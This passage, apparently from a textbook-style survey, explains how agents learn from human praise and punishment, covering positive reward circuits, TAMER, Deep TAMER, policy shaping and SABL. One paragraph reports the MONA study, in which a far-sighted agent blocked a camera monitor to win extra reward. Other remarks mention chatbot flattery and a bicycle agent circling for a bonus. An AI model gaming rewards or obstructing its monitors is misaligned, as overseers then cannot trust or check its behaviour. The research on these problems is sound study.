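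In the example with A and B, if reaching the goal returns the agent to A, then finishing earns 10.9 every two steps for ever. At γ = 0.99, its value becomes 10.9 / 0.0199, or about 548, while the loop between A and B is still worth 25.4. Now suppose a trainer gives too much reward by the same amount c on every step. In a continuing task, this adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But in an episodic task, it adds most to the policies that avoid finishing.

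With 107 trainers and the same five discount factors, the frogs now learned about equally well at every γ below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Far-sighted frogs also coped better with changes to the task. Knox and Stone placed the frogs that had reached the water five times in ten cells away from the best route, many of which they might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best route just before the end, nine of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The frogs may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could partly explain how they did from the ten cells. Still, a short-sighted learner has no reason to take a detour through cells where nobody has ever praised it.

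This success depended on the maze being small enough for the program to update its estimates for every cell between moves. Most tasks are far too large for that, so agents usually update their estimates mainly for nearby states. Knox and Stone built a version of the algorithm that planned 40 steps ahead from the frog's current position, with γ still at 0.99. In the continuing maze, the median frog took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 when the program updated every cell.

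They suspect that the cause is again the mostly positive feedback. Because all estimates start at zero, this feedback often makes the cells that the agent updates look better than the ones it hasn't reached. The frog stays near its starting point, so the trainer never gets a chance to praise the moves near the water. Starting with high estimates for unknown cells would encourage exploration, but the frog would then spend a long time doing things its trainer had already punished.

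With this more limited planning, making the task continuing did not clearly improve overall success, though it may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the frogs that found the shortest route early on, four of 11 later lapsed in the continuing version and seven of nine in the episodic version, but with so few frogs the difference could be chance. When Knox and Stone repeated the car experiment as a continuing task, the car did better than before at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but still did very badly above 0.9.

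A last experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water. Full planning in a continuing task again worked best. In the episodic version, however, the frogs with limited planning succeeded more often than those with full planning. Poorer planning can help an agent do the task when its objective is wrong, and Knox and Stone think it helped here by making the frogs less likely to find the positive circuits.

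### Are trainers giving incentives or sending messages?

Trainers' tendency to praise more than they punish is only part of the explanation, since some trainers who mostly punished also created circuits. The deeper reason may be that people use praise and punishment to communicate rather than to set up incentives. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), set out two hypotheses about what trainers expect of a learner. If feedback is reinforcement, parents who give a toddler a sweet for using the toilet expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets. If it is communication, they expect him to conclude that using the toilet must be right, because otherwise they would not have given him one.

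Ho and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a formal learner. The reward-maximising learner adds up discounted feedback,

Q(s,a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …,

where f₀ is the feedback for the current action and the later terms are what it would receive by behaving as profitably as possible from then on. It picks the action with the highest Q.

The action-signalling learner asks which policy the trainer has in mind. It gives each candidate policy π* a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

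P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

The learner multiplies the likelihoods of all the feedback so far. In the researchers' version, feedback f has likelihood 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches π* and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it doesn't. A reward of +1 therefore multiplies the odds that π* includes the action by about seven, and silence leaves the odds unchanged. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct. A positive circuit doesn't harm the learner, because repeating it only adds evidence about which of those moves the trainer likes.

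The two learners behave identically when there is just one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever. To tell the hypotheses apart, Ho and colleagues used a task where the agent could go in circles. In a virtual grid of nine squares, a dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice and right twice to reach the house, staying on the path and off the four garden squares. The dog can also loop back to the start in six moves (up, up, right, down, down, left) by leaving the path at the top and returning through the garden. A trainer who gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one praises the first three moves, which follow the path, punishes the next two, which go into and through the garden, and praises the last, which leaves it. The loop earns a total of +2, so a reward maximiser has reason to repeat it.

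### What trainers did in the garden

In the first set of experiments, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). Their total feedback for the six-move loop averaged +1.20. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported that this total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. The researchers also computed the behaviour that would maximise reward under each person's feedback at γ = 0.99, and for 38 of the 39 it involved going in circles.

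These trainers' average response over all moves was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. A trainer can therefore be balanced overall and still create a loop of moves that earns more praise than punishment, as long as she praises the right steps more than she punishes the steps back.

Ho and colleagues checked whether the trainers had pictured dogs that never think ahead, for which a circuit would be harmless. They asked what a dog would prefer, and 35 of the 39 said it would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than nothing. Most of them evidently believed that a dog would accept some punishment for the sake of later reward.

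The feedback fell mainly into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. The second pattern is worse for a reward maximiser, because the dog can keep collecting reward by walking up and down the path. Making the task continuing might not help either, because walking up and down would earn as much per step as walking home unless the last step brought extra reward. In the 2015 analysis, only one of the 39 trainers gave feedback that suited a reward maximiser.

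A shock or a biscuit is a physical incentive, while a scolding is closer to a message, so combining them in one scale might have made the result harder to interpret. In a follow-up with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

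The second set followed one dog over several days, because a trainer might praise every step at first and later stop. The 37 trainers believed they were teaching the dog, but its improvement was scripted. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-move loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was still +0.67, and the total was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers. In a longer version, 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop on day 12. By then the average total was +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

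Some trainers do seem to wean the dog off rewards, which is the best evidence in these experiments for the reinforcement hypothesis. But they did so slowly, and even on day 12 they still praised correct steps along the path. A trainer thinking about incentives could have cut this praise much sooner or punished the dog more harshly for entering the garden. The decline in praise also fits a different idea, that praise depends on how much better an action is than the dog's usual behaviour.

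### When the learner exploits its trainer

In the third set, the dogs learned from the feedback, so trainers could see the consequences of their circuits. Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 people each, and divided the people in each experiment equally among six learners. Two were action-signalling learners, which started with different estimates of how likely each policy was. The other four were reward maximisers. Two learned by trial and error through a form of Q-learning, and two had the map and used it to plan, as VI-TAMER does. In each reward-maximising pair, one learner started with neutral estimates and the other with optimistic ones, which made it explore more. Training lasted ten game days of up to ten steps each.

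The researchers first used simulated trainers to check that people had a fair chance of succeeding. One simulated trainer mildly punished the dog for stepping into the garden or going backwards, and gave a large reward only when it entered the house from the path. All six learners eventually learned the task, including the two that treated the trainer's feedback as messages. A second simulated trainer praised every correct move and succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

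The human trainers got results like those of the second simulated trainer. They taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to wander along the path collecting praise. In the first experiment, the dogs made a random move 20% of the time, which might have obscured their behaviour. The second experiment removed the random moves, and the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. In all three experiments, people were significantly more successful with the action-signalling learners.

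Trainers could have helped by cutting their praise for steps along the path when the learner was exploiting it, but Ho and colleagues found no sign that they did so in any of the three experiments. In the first experiment, trainers gave slightly more of this praise to learners that planned with a map, which are the best at exploiting it. Those learners were also harder to teach overall than the trial-and-error ones.

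Trainers' failure to adapt their feedback makes the communication hypothesis convincing, but it doesn't quite settle what they intend. Designing good incentives is hard, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive circuits by mistake. A trainer might see the dog pacing, want to discourage it, and not realise that her praise for the path caused it. The experiments measured feedback, which looks much the same whether she is sending messages or trying to set incentives and failing. The difference matters less to someone designing a learner, because maximising this feedback leads to the wrong behaviour in both cases.

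Work on punishment provides more direct evidence about intentions. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments on how people expect punishment to work. People expected harmless punishments that carried a clear message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred them. If they saw punishment only as an incentive, they should have expected harmless punishments to have little effect. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the person being punished could work out what the punishment meant. Because these findings are about expectations, they are better evidence of how trainers use punishment than of how well it works.

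Ho and colleagues describe research on learners that supports the same conclusion. When people think a teacher doesn't know how able they are, they take praise as good news about themselves. When they think the teacher does know, they can take it as bad news, perhaps because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expects little of them. A learner that only added up praise would not make this distinction.

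### Where maximising praise has worked

Maximising the trainer's reward has still worked in some cases. In Sophie's Kitchen, 17 of the 18 trainers taught the robot to bake the cake, although its algorithm maximised their reward and misread their guidance. Sophie's moderate discount factor (γ = 0.75) probably helped. An endless loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99 but only 2 at γ = 0.75, so at 0.75 a reward for getting the task right can easily outweigh it. The continuing version of Kermitbot's maze shows that even γ = 0.99 can work if the agent plans well enough.

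Trainers can also adjust to some extent. Sophie's trainers used object messages less over time, once they noticed that clicking on an object made no difference. In the episodic maze, people who happened to get a far-sighted frog punished it more than others did. Knox and Stone's figures can't show whether these people had learned what worked, as the trainer in the γ = 0.9 group did, or were just reacting to a frog that kept going in circles. Ho and colleagues' trainers had a harder problem, because they needed to stop praising correct steps.

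The learners in the garden also had nothing to gain or lose except feedback, whereas real dogs get tired. In the example with A and B, suppose the effort of each move subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. At γ = 0.99, the value of looping falls from 25.4 to about 5.4, while finishing is still worth 10.5, so the agent goes to the goal. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they left out effort. They also accept that the two hypotheses overlap. Praise can mean "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and people would find it very odd to use electric shocks to mean "well done".

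The strongest argument for maximising reward is that if the trainer's feedback expresses a goal, a far-sighted agent can reach it from places she never thought about, and could even find a better route than the one she had in mind. A myopic learner loses these advantages. Knox and Stone still recommend myopic learning for practical use, because the problems of limited planning are hard to avoid in large tasks. They recommend far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research.

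## Learning to predict the trainer's approval

For practical use, Knox and Stone recommend TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a myopic learner they had built years earlier. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would react to each action it could take now, and takes the action with the best predicted reaction.

### From key presses to an approval model

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tried the method on Tetris, a game in which pieces fall into a grid ten cells wide and 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The agent chose where each piece should land. Its approval model described a landing place by how it would change 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block above them). The predicted approval is a weighted sum of these changes,

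R̂(s,a) = Σ wᵢ Δfᵢ,

where Δfᵢ is the change in feature i and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. All the weights start at zero, so at first the agent chooses at random. When the trainer gives feedback h, the program adjusts every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α (h − R̂(s,a)) Δfᵢ.

Suppose holes are the only feature and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first piece creates one hole, and the trainer presses the punishment key, giving feedback of −1. The model had predicted 0, so the weight for holes becomes −0.1. After that, two new holes anywhere on the board lower the predicted approval by 0.2. A single press has changed the agent's behaviour in positions the trainer has never seen. This is supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples. Each action is an example, and the trainer's feedback is its label.

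On a step with no feedback, TAMER does not change its weights, because the trainer may have stopped watching or may be satisfied. In faster tasks, feedback could refer to any of several recent actions. To handle this, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used the shares of credit described earlier. They multiplied the features of each recent action by its share and made one update from the sum. Some later versions give each recent action its own label, equal to its share of the feedback.

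The agent behaves as the trainer wants if the model ranks the best action first in each state, even if its predictions don't match her real reactions. The agent can also discover new behaviour without random moves. It repeats a bad action only until her punishments push the prediction for that action below the prediction for another, which it then tries. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

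The model has to predict approval from the action as well as the state. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, found that an agent learned almost nothing when its model used the state alone. To teach such an agent, a trainer would have to give feedback that ranks all possible states correctly. When the model includes the action, the trainer's feedback only has to rank the best action highest in each state.

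### Why TAMER ignores future feedback

Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval is the same as setting γ to 0. The justification is that the trainer has already looked ahead. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but will lead to trouble. A program that computes task reward might give 0 until the end of the game, and the agent would then have to work out which of its moves lost the game. A trainer who sees the trouble coming can punish the move at once.

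If the trainer's feedback already includes an action's long-term consequences, it works as an action value rather than a reward. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes TAMER as equivalent to learning Q*, the action values of the best possible policy, directly from the trainer. Adding up the predictions over future steps would then count the same consequences several times. Suppose two routes lead to the same goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each of the three moves on the direct route and +0.9 for each of the five moves on a detour. A myopic agent compares 1 with 0.9 and takes the direct route. An agent with γ = 1 adds up the feedback along each route, compares 3 with 4.5, and takes the detour.

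A newer argument for myopic learning comes from AI safety research. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that an agent will learn a multi-step strategy that earns high reward but that nobody wanted and its overseer might not understand. It trains the agent on immediate reward only, and includes in that reward the overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but it has no incentive to learn one unless each step looks good to the overseer. In one test, an agent had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both in for more reward. The myopic agent pushed in one block, as intended.

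This protection limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players during a 2016 match and turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depends on a person's approval for each step would probably never learn such a move. Myopia also doesn't help when a single action wins undeserved approval, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Farquhar and colleagues also require the overseer to judge a step by how promising it looks, before seeing the result. When they computed approval from simulated outcomes instead, the unwanted strategies came back.

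For a trainer with two keys, the more immediate drawback is the extra work. Knox, Stone and Breazeal explain in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that she has to show the agent what is right in every context, such as turning left at a certain corner, which is harder than rewarding it for reaching the goal. The agent also can't find another way when a step becomes impossible, as happened when Knox and Stone blocked the best route in Kermitbot's maze.

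The claim that trainers look ahead also began as a conjecture, and the experiments with the dog in the garden only partly support it. TAMER would work well with the trainers who rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. But others rewarded any step onto the path, and an approval model trained on their feedback would rate walking forwards and backwards about equally. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the predicted approval of its next action, so it would have little reason to prefer walking forwards.

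### Fast learning with a low ceiling

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the Tetris agent. By its third game, it cleared an average of about 66 lines. Knox and Stone found no earlier algorithm that had learned nearly as fast and kept its performance, but several earlier algorithms eventually played far better.

| Method | Best average (lines per game) | Games needed to reach it |
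|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. It eventually cleared almost 50 times as many lines as TAMER, but needed 500 times as many games. It also started with weights that its designers had set by hand, which already cleared about 30 lines a game. TAMER started from scratch, but its trainers had already practised on two agents, and Knox and Stone reported results only for the third.

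The features can't fully explain why TAMER's performance levelled off so low, because some of the much better programs used the same ones. Knox and Stone suspect the fixed learning rate, which keeps changing the weights after every press. They also suggest that a weighted sum of these features may be good enough to choose moves but not to predict a person's reactions. More feedback probably wouldn't have helped, since most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

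The difference was smaller in the task with the simulated car. Knox and Stone compared the agents of 19 trainers with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns from task reward. They tuned one version of it to do well over three attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, the trained cars beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five attempts, after which they were about equal to the second. The cars of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15, so technical knowledge apparently didn't matter.

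### Training a physical robot

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Its approval model used the distance and direction of an object that the trainer carried around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

The model predicted approval from stored feedback rather than from learned weights. To predict the approval for turning left, for example, the program found the most similar situations in which Nexi had turned left before and averaged the feedback from them. It used the square root of the number of situations available, rounded down, so it averaged five out of 25 and ten out of 100. A single mistaken press therefore mattered less as training went on. The program also shrank the feedback from less similar situations towards zero,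 so that an early punishment for turning left wouldn't permanently stop Nexi from turning left.

Nexi learned five behaviours with the same program, and only the feedback and the way the trainer moved the object differed between them. It learned to go up to the object, to keep a conversational distance from it, to look away from it, to move away when the object came up behind it, and to turn from side to side, like a child who wants a toy back, unless the object was in front of it. Learning to go up to the object took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the other behaviours took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each.

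Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer and the program had different information. When the trainer carried the object out of range of the cameras tracking it, the program kept using its last known position. Nexi then turned towards where the object had been, and the model assigned the trainer's feedback to the wrong situation. An alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object solved the problem. Nexi was also slow to start moving after each new decision, so the researchers made every action last at least 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see what she was judging.

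The study's main limit is that Knox, who had designed TAMER, was the only trainer. He knew that each press would be applied to roughly the last second of the robot's behaviour, so he could time his presses accordingly. The shorter times for the last four behaviours don't show that those behaviours were easier, because by then Knox had the alarm, a better teaching strategy and another half day of practice.

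### Learning from the screen

Researchers had chosen the features for both Nexi's model, which had two, and the Tetris model, which had 22. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn from the image on the screen instead. They used the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases a ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent received the last two frames of the game, or 51,200 numbers. A 15-minute session produced about a thousand pieces of feedback, which was too few for the agent to learn from scratch what to look for in the frames.

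Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the system before the human trainer arrived. They recorded frames from a game played at random, then trained one neural network to compress them to 100 numbers and another to rebuild the frames from those numbers. The second network can do this only if the 100 numbers keep most of what is in the picture. During training with a person, the compression network stayed fixed, and a much smaller network learned to predict approval for each of the four possible actions from the 100 numbers.

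They also used each piece of feedback many times. The program stored every press with the frames and actions it might refer to, and trained on a random sample of these records every ten steps. Trainers gave feedback only about once every 25 steps, so most of the learning happened between presses.

The third change was to the error the program tries to reduce. The 2009 version compares the feedback with a weighted average of its predictions for the recent actions. If three actions are equally likely to have caused a +1, predictions of 3, 0 and 0 average to 1, so the error is zero even though all three predictions are wrong. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the feedback separately and moves each one towards 1 by an amount that depends on how likely it is that the trainer meant that action.

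Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each, after ten minutes of practice. The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. This is good evidence that people can teach a task they can't do well themselves, though each trainer had played only two games. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues attribute this failure to TAMER's weighted sum, which is too simple for raw images. Because they made all three changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the stored feedback or the new error contributed. They also tested only one game.

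The trainers mostly waited to see how many pins fell, which took two to four seconds. The program allowed for delays of up to four seconds, and it did worse with a narrower range based on ordinary reaction times. Waiting for the pins makes the feedback more accurate, but it also means the trainers were judging results, not just how promising the actions looked. This is harmless in a bowling game, but in a task where an agent could make a bad result look good, judging results would break Farquhar and colleagues' rule.

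### Judging a robot's plans

A myopic trainer's work is much harder with a robot arm, which may make hundreds of small movements to pick up a pan. Few people could say whether any one of those movements was good. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of judgements by giving the robot ready-made skills such as picking, placing and pushing. The agent had to learn only which skill to use and where to use it. Each skill replaces about 100 small movements, so the trainer judges once instead of about 100 times.

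Skills also let the trainer respond before the robot acts. The program marks the proposed action on a camera image, for instance with a red dot where the gripper would close, and the trainer presses a key for good or bad. The robot carries out only the actions she approves. Knox, Stone and Breazeal had hoped for something like this with Nexi, so that a trainer could punish a harmful action before the robot took it. This approach also fits Farquhar and colleagues' rule, because the trainer approves a plan before seeing its result.

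The robot learned to sweep a toy into a dustpan, to put a toy in a drawer and close it, and to cook a sausage and put it in a bun. With the same amount of feedback, a version of TAMER in which the trainer judged each small movement never completed any of these tasks. Most early proposals are bad, so the program trained its model on equal numbers of approved and rejected actions to keep it from learning to predict rejection every time. The program also received a small automatic penalty for choosing a place far from any relevant object, so the trainer wasn't its only source of information.

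This evidence is limited because only one person trained each of the three tasks. That person made two attempts, and the second went much better than the first. Hiranaka and colleagues take this to mean that trainers quickly learn to give better feedback, but the results don't show how well a newcomer would do. The simulated experiments can't show this either, because a program gave the feedback.

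### Approval models since 2025

Few recent systems use TAMER as Knox and Stone designed it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) uses the original design to study how a robot's appearance affects its trainers' bias towards praise. More often, researchers have kept the approval model and dropped the myopic choice of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method that companies use to train language models, counts TAMER among the first similar approaches. In both methods, people judge behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns from the model.

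Two methods of this kind replace live feedback with ratings of recorded clips. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) fits a model whose predictions, added up over a clip, match the rating. In the study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people spent about an hour rating clips of simulated robots, and a standard learning algorithm then trained a new agent on the resulting model. Rating whole clips gives some protection against positive circuits, because a person can give a low rating to a clip in which the agent goes round in circles, even if she would have praised several of the steps live. However, she no longer teaches the agent as it acts, so she can't see it respond. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps the live feedback and uses it to train a model that can take over from the trainer.

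Much of the current work in robot manipulation relies on people taking control when the robot goes wrong. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system that learns from these takeovers and from the robot's own behaviour on four real tasks, with no model that scores actions. A takeover corrects the robot and also signals disapproval, since people don't take over when the robot is doing well. The closest these systems come to praise is the person letting the robot continue. *ReF-HIL* (2026) lists several methods that use the disapproval, either by penalising the behaviour that led to the takeover or by rating the person's actions above the ones they replaced.

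### When the same action stops earning the same praise

TAMER's model predicts approval from the state and the action, so it gives the same prediction for the same action whether the agent is a beginner or has done it correctly a hundred times. Zhang and colleagues identify this as the assumption that separates TAMER from COACH, and it is TAMER's main weakness.

Knox and Stone expected the problem from the start, and in 2008 they called human reward a moving target. Knox, Fasel and Stone describe someone teaching a dog to touch a coloured circle on a wall. She first rewards it for going near the wall. Once it does that reliably, she saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. The researchers had not tested this idea, but they cite Cobot, the character in a virtual world, which received less and less feedback even as it learned what its users liked.

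Their answer, giving recent feedback more weight, keeps the model up to date only for actions the agent is still taking. Suppose an agent in the dog's place has learned to expect 0.6 for going near the wall and 1 for touching the circle, so it touches the circle. The trainer comes to take this for granted and starts giving only 0.3 for each touch. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for touching falls to 0.59 after four more touches. The prediction for going near the wall is still 0.6, because the agent last did that when the trainer gave praise more easily. The agent goes back to the worse behaviour, and the trainer has to scold it for something she once taught it to do.

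Deep TAMER's stored feedback could make this worse. The program keeps every press from the session. When it retrains on them, it samples old and new presses equally often, so a judgement from the first minute counts as much as one from the last. Fifteen minutes of bowling may be too short for a trainer's standards to change much, but a household robot might learn from the same person for years. Discarding old feedback would help with the drift, but the model would also forget lessons that still apply. To predict that praise will fade as the agent improves, the model would need the agent's current behaviour as a third input.

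## Treating feedback as evidence about the right action

When a trainer's praise for an action weakens, a TAMER agent rates that action lower, even though weak praise still suggests that the action was right. Policy shaping methods instead treat each reaction as evidence about what the trainer wants the agent to do.

### Counting labels for and against an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced the approach with an algorithm named Advise. The trainer labels an action "right" or "wrong", or says nothing. For each action in each state, the agent computes Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The designer supplies an estimate of C, the trainer's consistency, which is the probability that any one label is correct. The chance that the action is right is then

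C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Suppose C is 0.8. A right action gets the label "right" 80% of the time and a wrong action gets it 20% of the time, so each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by four, and each "wrong" label divides them by four. If the odds start even, three "right" labels raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. If C is 0.6, each "right" label multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and three of them give a probability of about 0.77. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many the trainer gives.

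Advise uses only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels, so three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as ten "right" and seven "wrong". A learner that averaged the labels as +1 and −1 would predict 1 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. It would also predict 1 after a single "right" label, whereas Advise's estimate of the probability that the action is right rises with each "right" label.

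The formula looks at one action at a time. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has only one right action in mind for each state, so evidence for one action counts against the others. The agent then gives each action the weight

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If Kermitbot's trainer has labelled "up" right once and "left" wrong once, and C is 0.8, the weights are 4 for up, 0.25 for left and 1 for each of the two moves she hasn't labelled. The frog would go up 64% of the time, left 4% of the time, and in each of the other directions 16% of the time.

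In this arithmetic, Griffith and colleagues make the generous assumption that the trainer knows the right action and that random errors sometimes change the label the agent receives. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but a trainer who has misunderstood the task makes the same error every time. With C at 0.8, if she labels a wrong action "right" five times, Advise calculates odds of 1,024 to 1 that the action is right. Advise keeps separate counts for every state, so a label teaches the agent nothing about similar states. It also assumes that each label refers to the action the agent has just taken.

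### What silence can mean

Advise learns nothing from a trainer's silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point out that this can waste information. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, silence means the action was correct.

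Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) describes a trainer's habits with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊, and if she thinks it was wrong, with probability μ₋. Silence therefore has these probabilities:

after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋  
after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

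Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, rewards nearly everything she thinks is right (μ₊ = 0.1) and ignores nearly everything she thinks is wrong (μ₋ = 0.9). She is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence divides the odds that the action was right by about six. A punishment divides them by 19, so two silences lower the odds more than one punishment does. If μ₊ and μ₋ were swapped, each silence would multiply the odds by about six. If they were equal, silence would not change the odds, as in Advise.

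SABL starts by assuming every action is equally likely to be right, updates the probabilities after each reaction or silence, and takes the action most likely to be right. It ignores how strong the feedback is, since several quick presses could express either certainty or frustration. If the trainer presses more than once for the same action, only the last press counts, so she can correct a mistake.

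The designer has to tell SABL the trainer's habits in advance, and a wrong guess can be disastrous. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there, and use the answer to interpret her silences elsewhere. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score,

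w₁ × (rewards − punishments) + w₂ × (silences).

The first bracket is Advise's Δ. The weight w₂ is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. I-SABL starts by treating all values of μ₊ and μ₋ as equally likely. It then alternates between estimating how likely each value is from the feedback so far and choosing actions again with the new weights, until its choices stop changing. A trainer who sometimes looks away adds silences after both right and wrong actions, which moves w₂ towards zero.

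### SABL with human trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with volunteers, many of whom had experience training dogs. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge. The dog ran to one of the four sides, and the volunteer had to teach it to run to the side the rat was coming from. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and decided when the training was finished.

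In the first study, 71 of the 126 participants finished training at least one dog. The researchers compared SABL with two learners that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1, then averaged the feedback. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the right response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

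Silence can't explain this result, because SABL ignored it, as the averaging learners did. SABL had been set to assume that the trainer was equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions. It differed from the averaging learners both in how it combined evidence and in counting only the last press for each action, and the study doesn't show which of these mattered more.

The second study tested the value of silence more directly. It compared I-SABL with SABL, which kept the same setting. Of 43 participants, 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at learning half or three-quarters of the responses, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This fits its design, since I-SABL has to learn some right answers before it can work out what silence means.

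The volunteers suited I-SABL well because in most sessions of the second study they rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. Paid online workers more often responded to both, and interpreting silence is less useful with such trainers.

In simulations on a grid of 15 by 15 cells, the agent had to work out which of 192 policies the trainer wanted. Each policy was the best route to some goal around some set of obstacles. A reaction in one cell was therefore evidence about the right action in all the others, as it was for the action-signalling learner that Ho and colleagues tested in the garden. With a trainer who mostly rewarded, I-SABL identified the policy after 69 steps on average. SABL took 153 steps when it ignored silence, and it failed in most runs when it assumed that the trainer mostly punished. With a trainer who responded to nearly everything, I-SABL took 44 steps and SABL 47,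 so inferring the trainer's habits did no harm even when it wasn't needed. With a trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed only 15 explicit reactions, because the trainer's silence confirmed more and more of the agent's moves as it improved. The simulated trainers followed the model's assumptions exactly, which real trainers won't.

### Adding praise to a task reward

In these experiments the agent learned only from the trainer's feedback. Many tasks also have their own reward, such as a game's score, which is usually accurate but slow to learn from. The simplest way to use both is to add the human reward to the task reward, but this can change which policy is best.

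In the earlier example with places A and B, suppose that the reward of 10 for reaching the goal comes from a program and only the other reactions come from the trainer. The sums are the same, so with γ = 0.99 the agent still goes back and forth forever. The task reward alone would have led it to the goal, but the trainer's reactions keep it away. Programmed bonuses can cause the same problem. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus.

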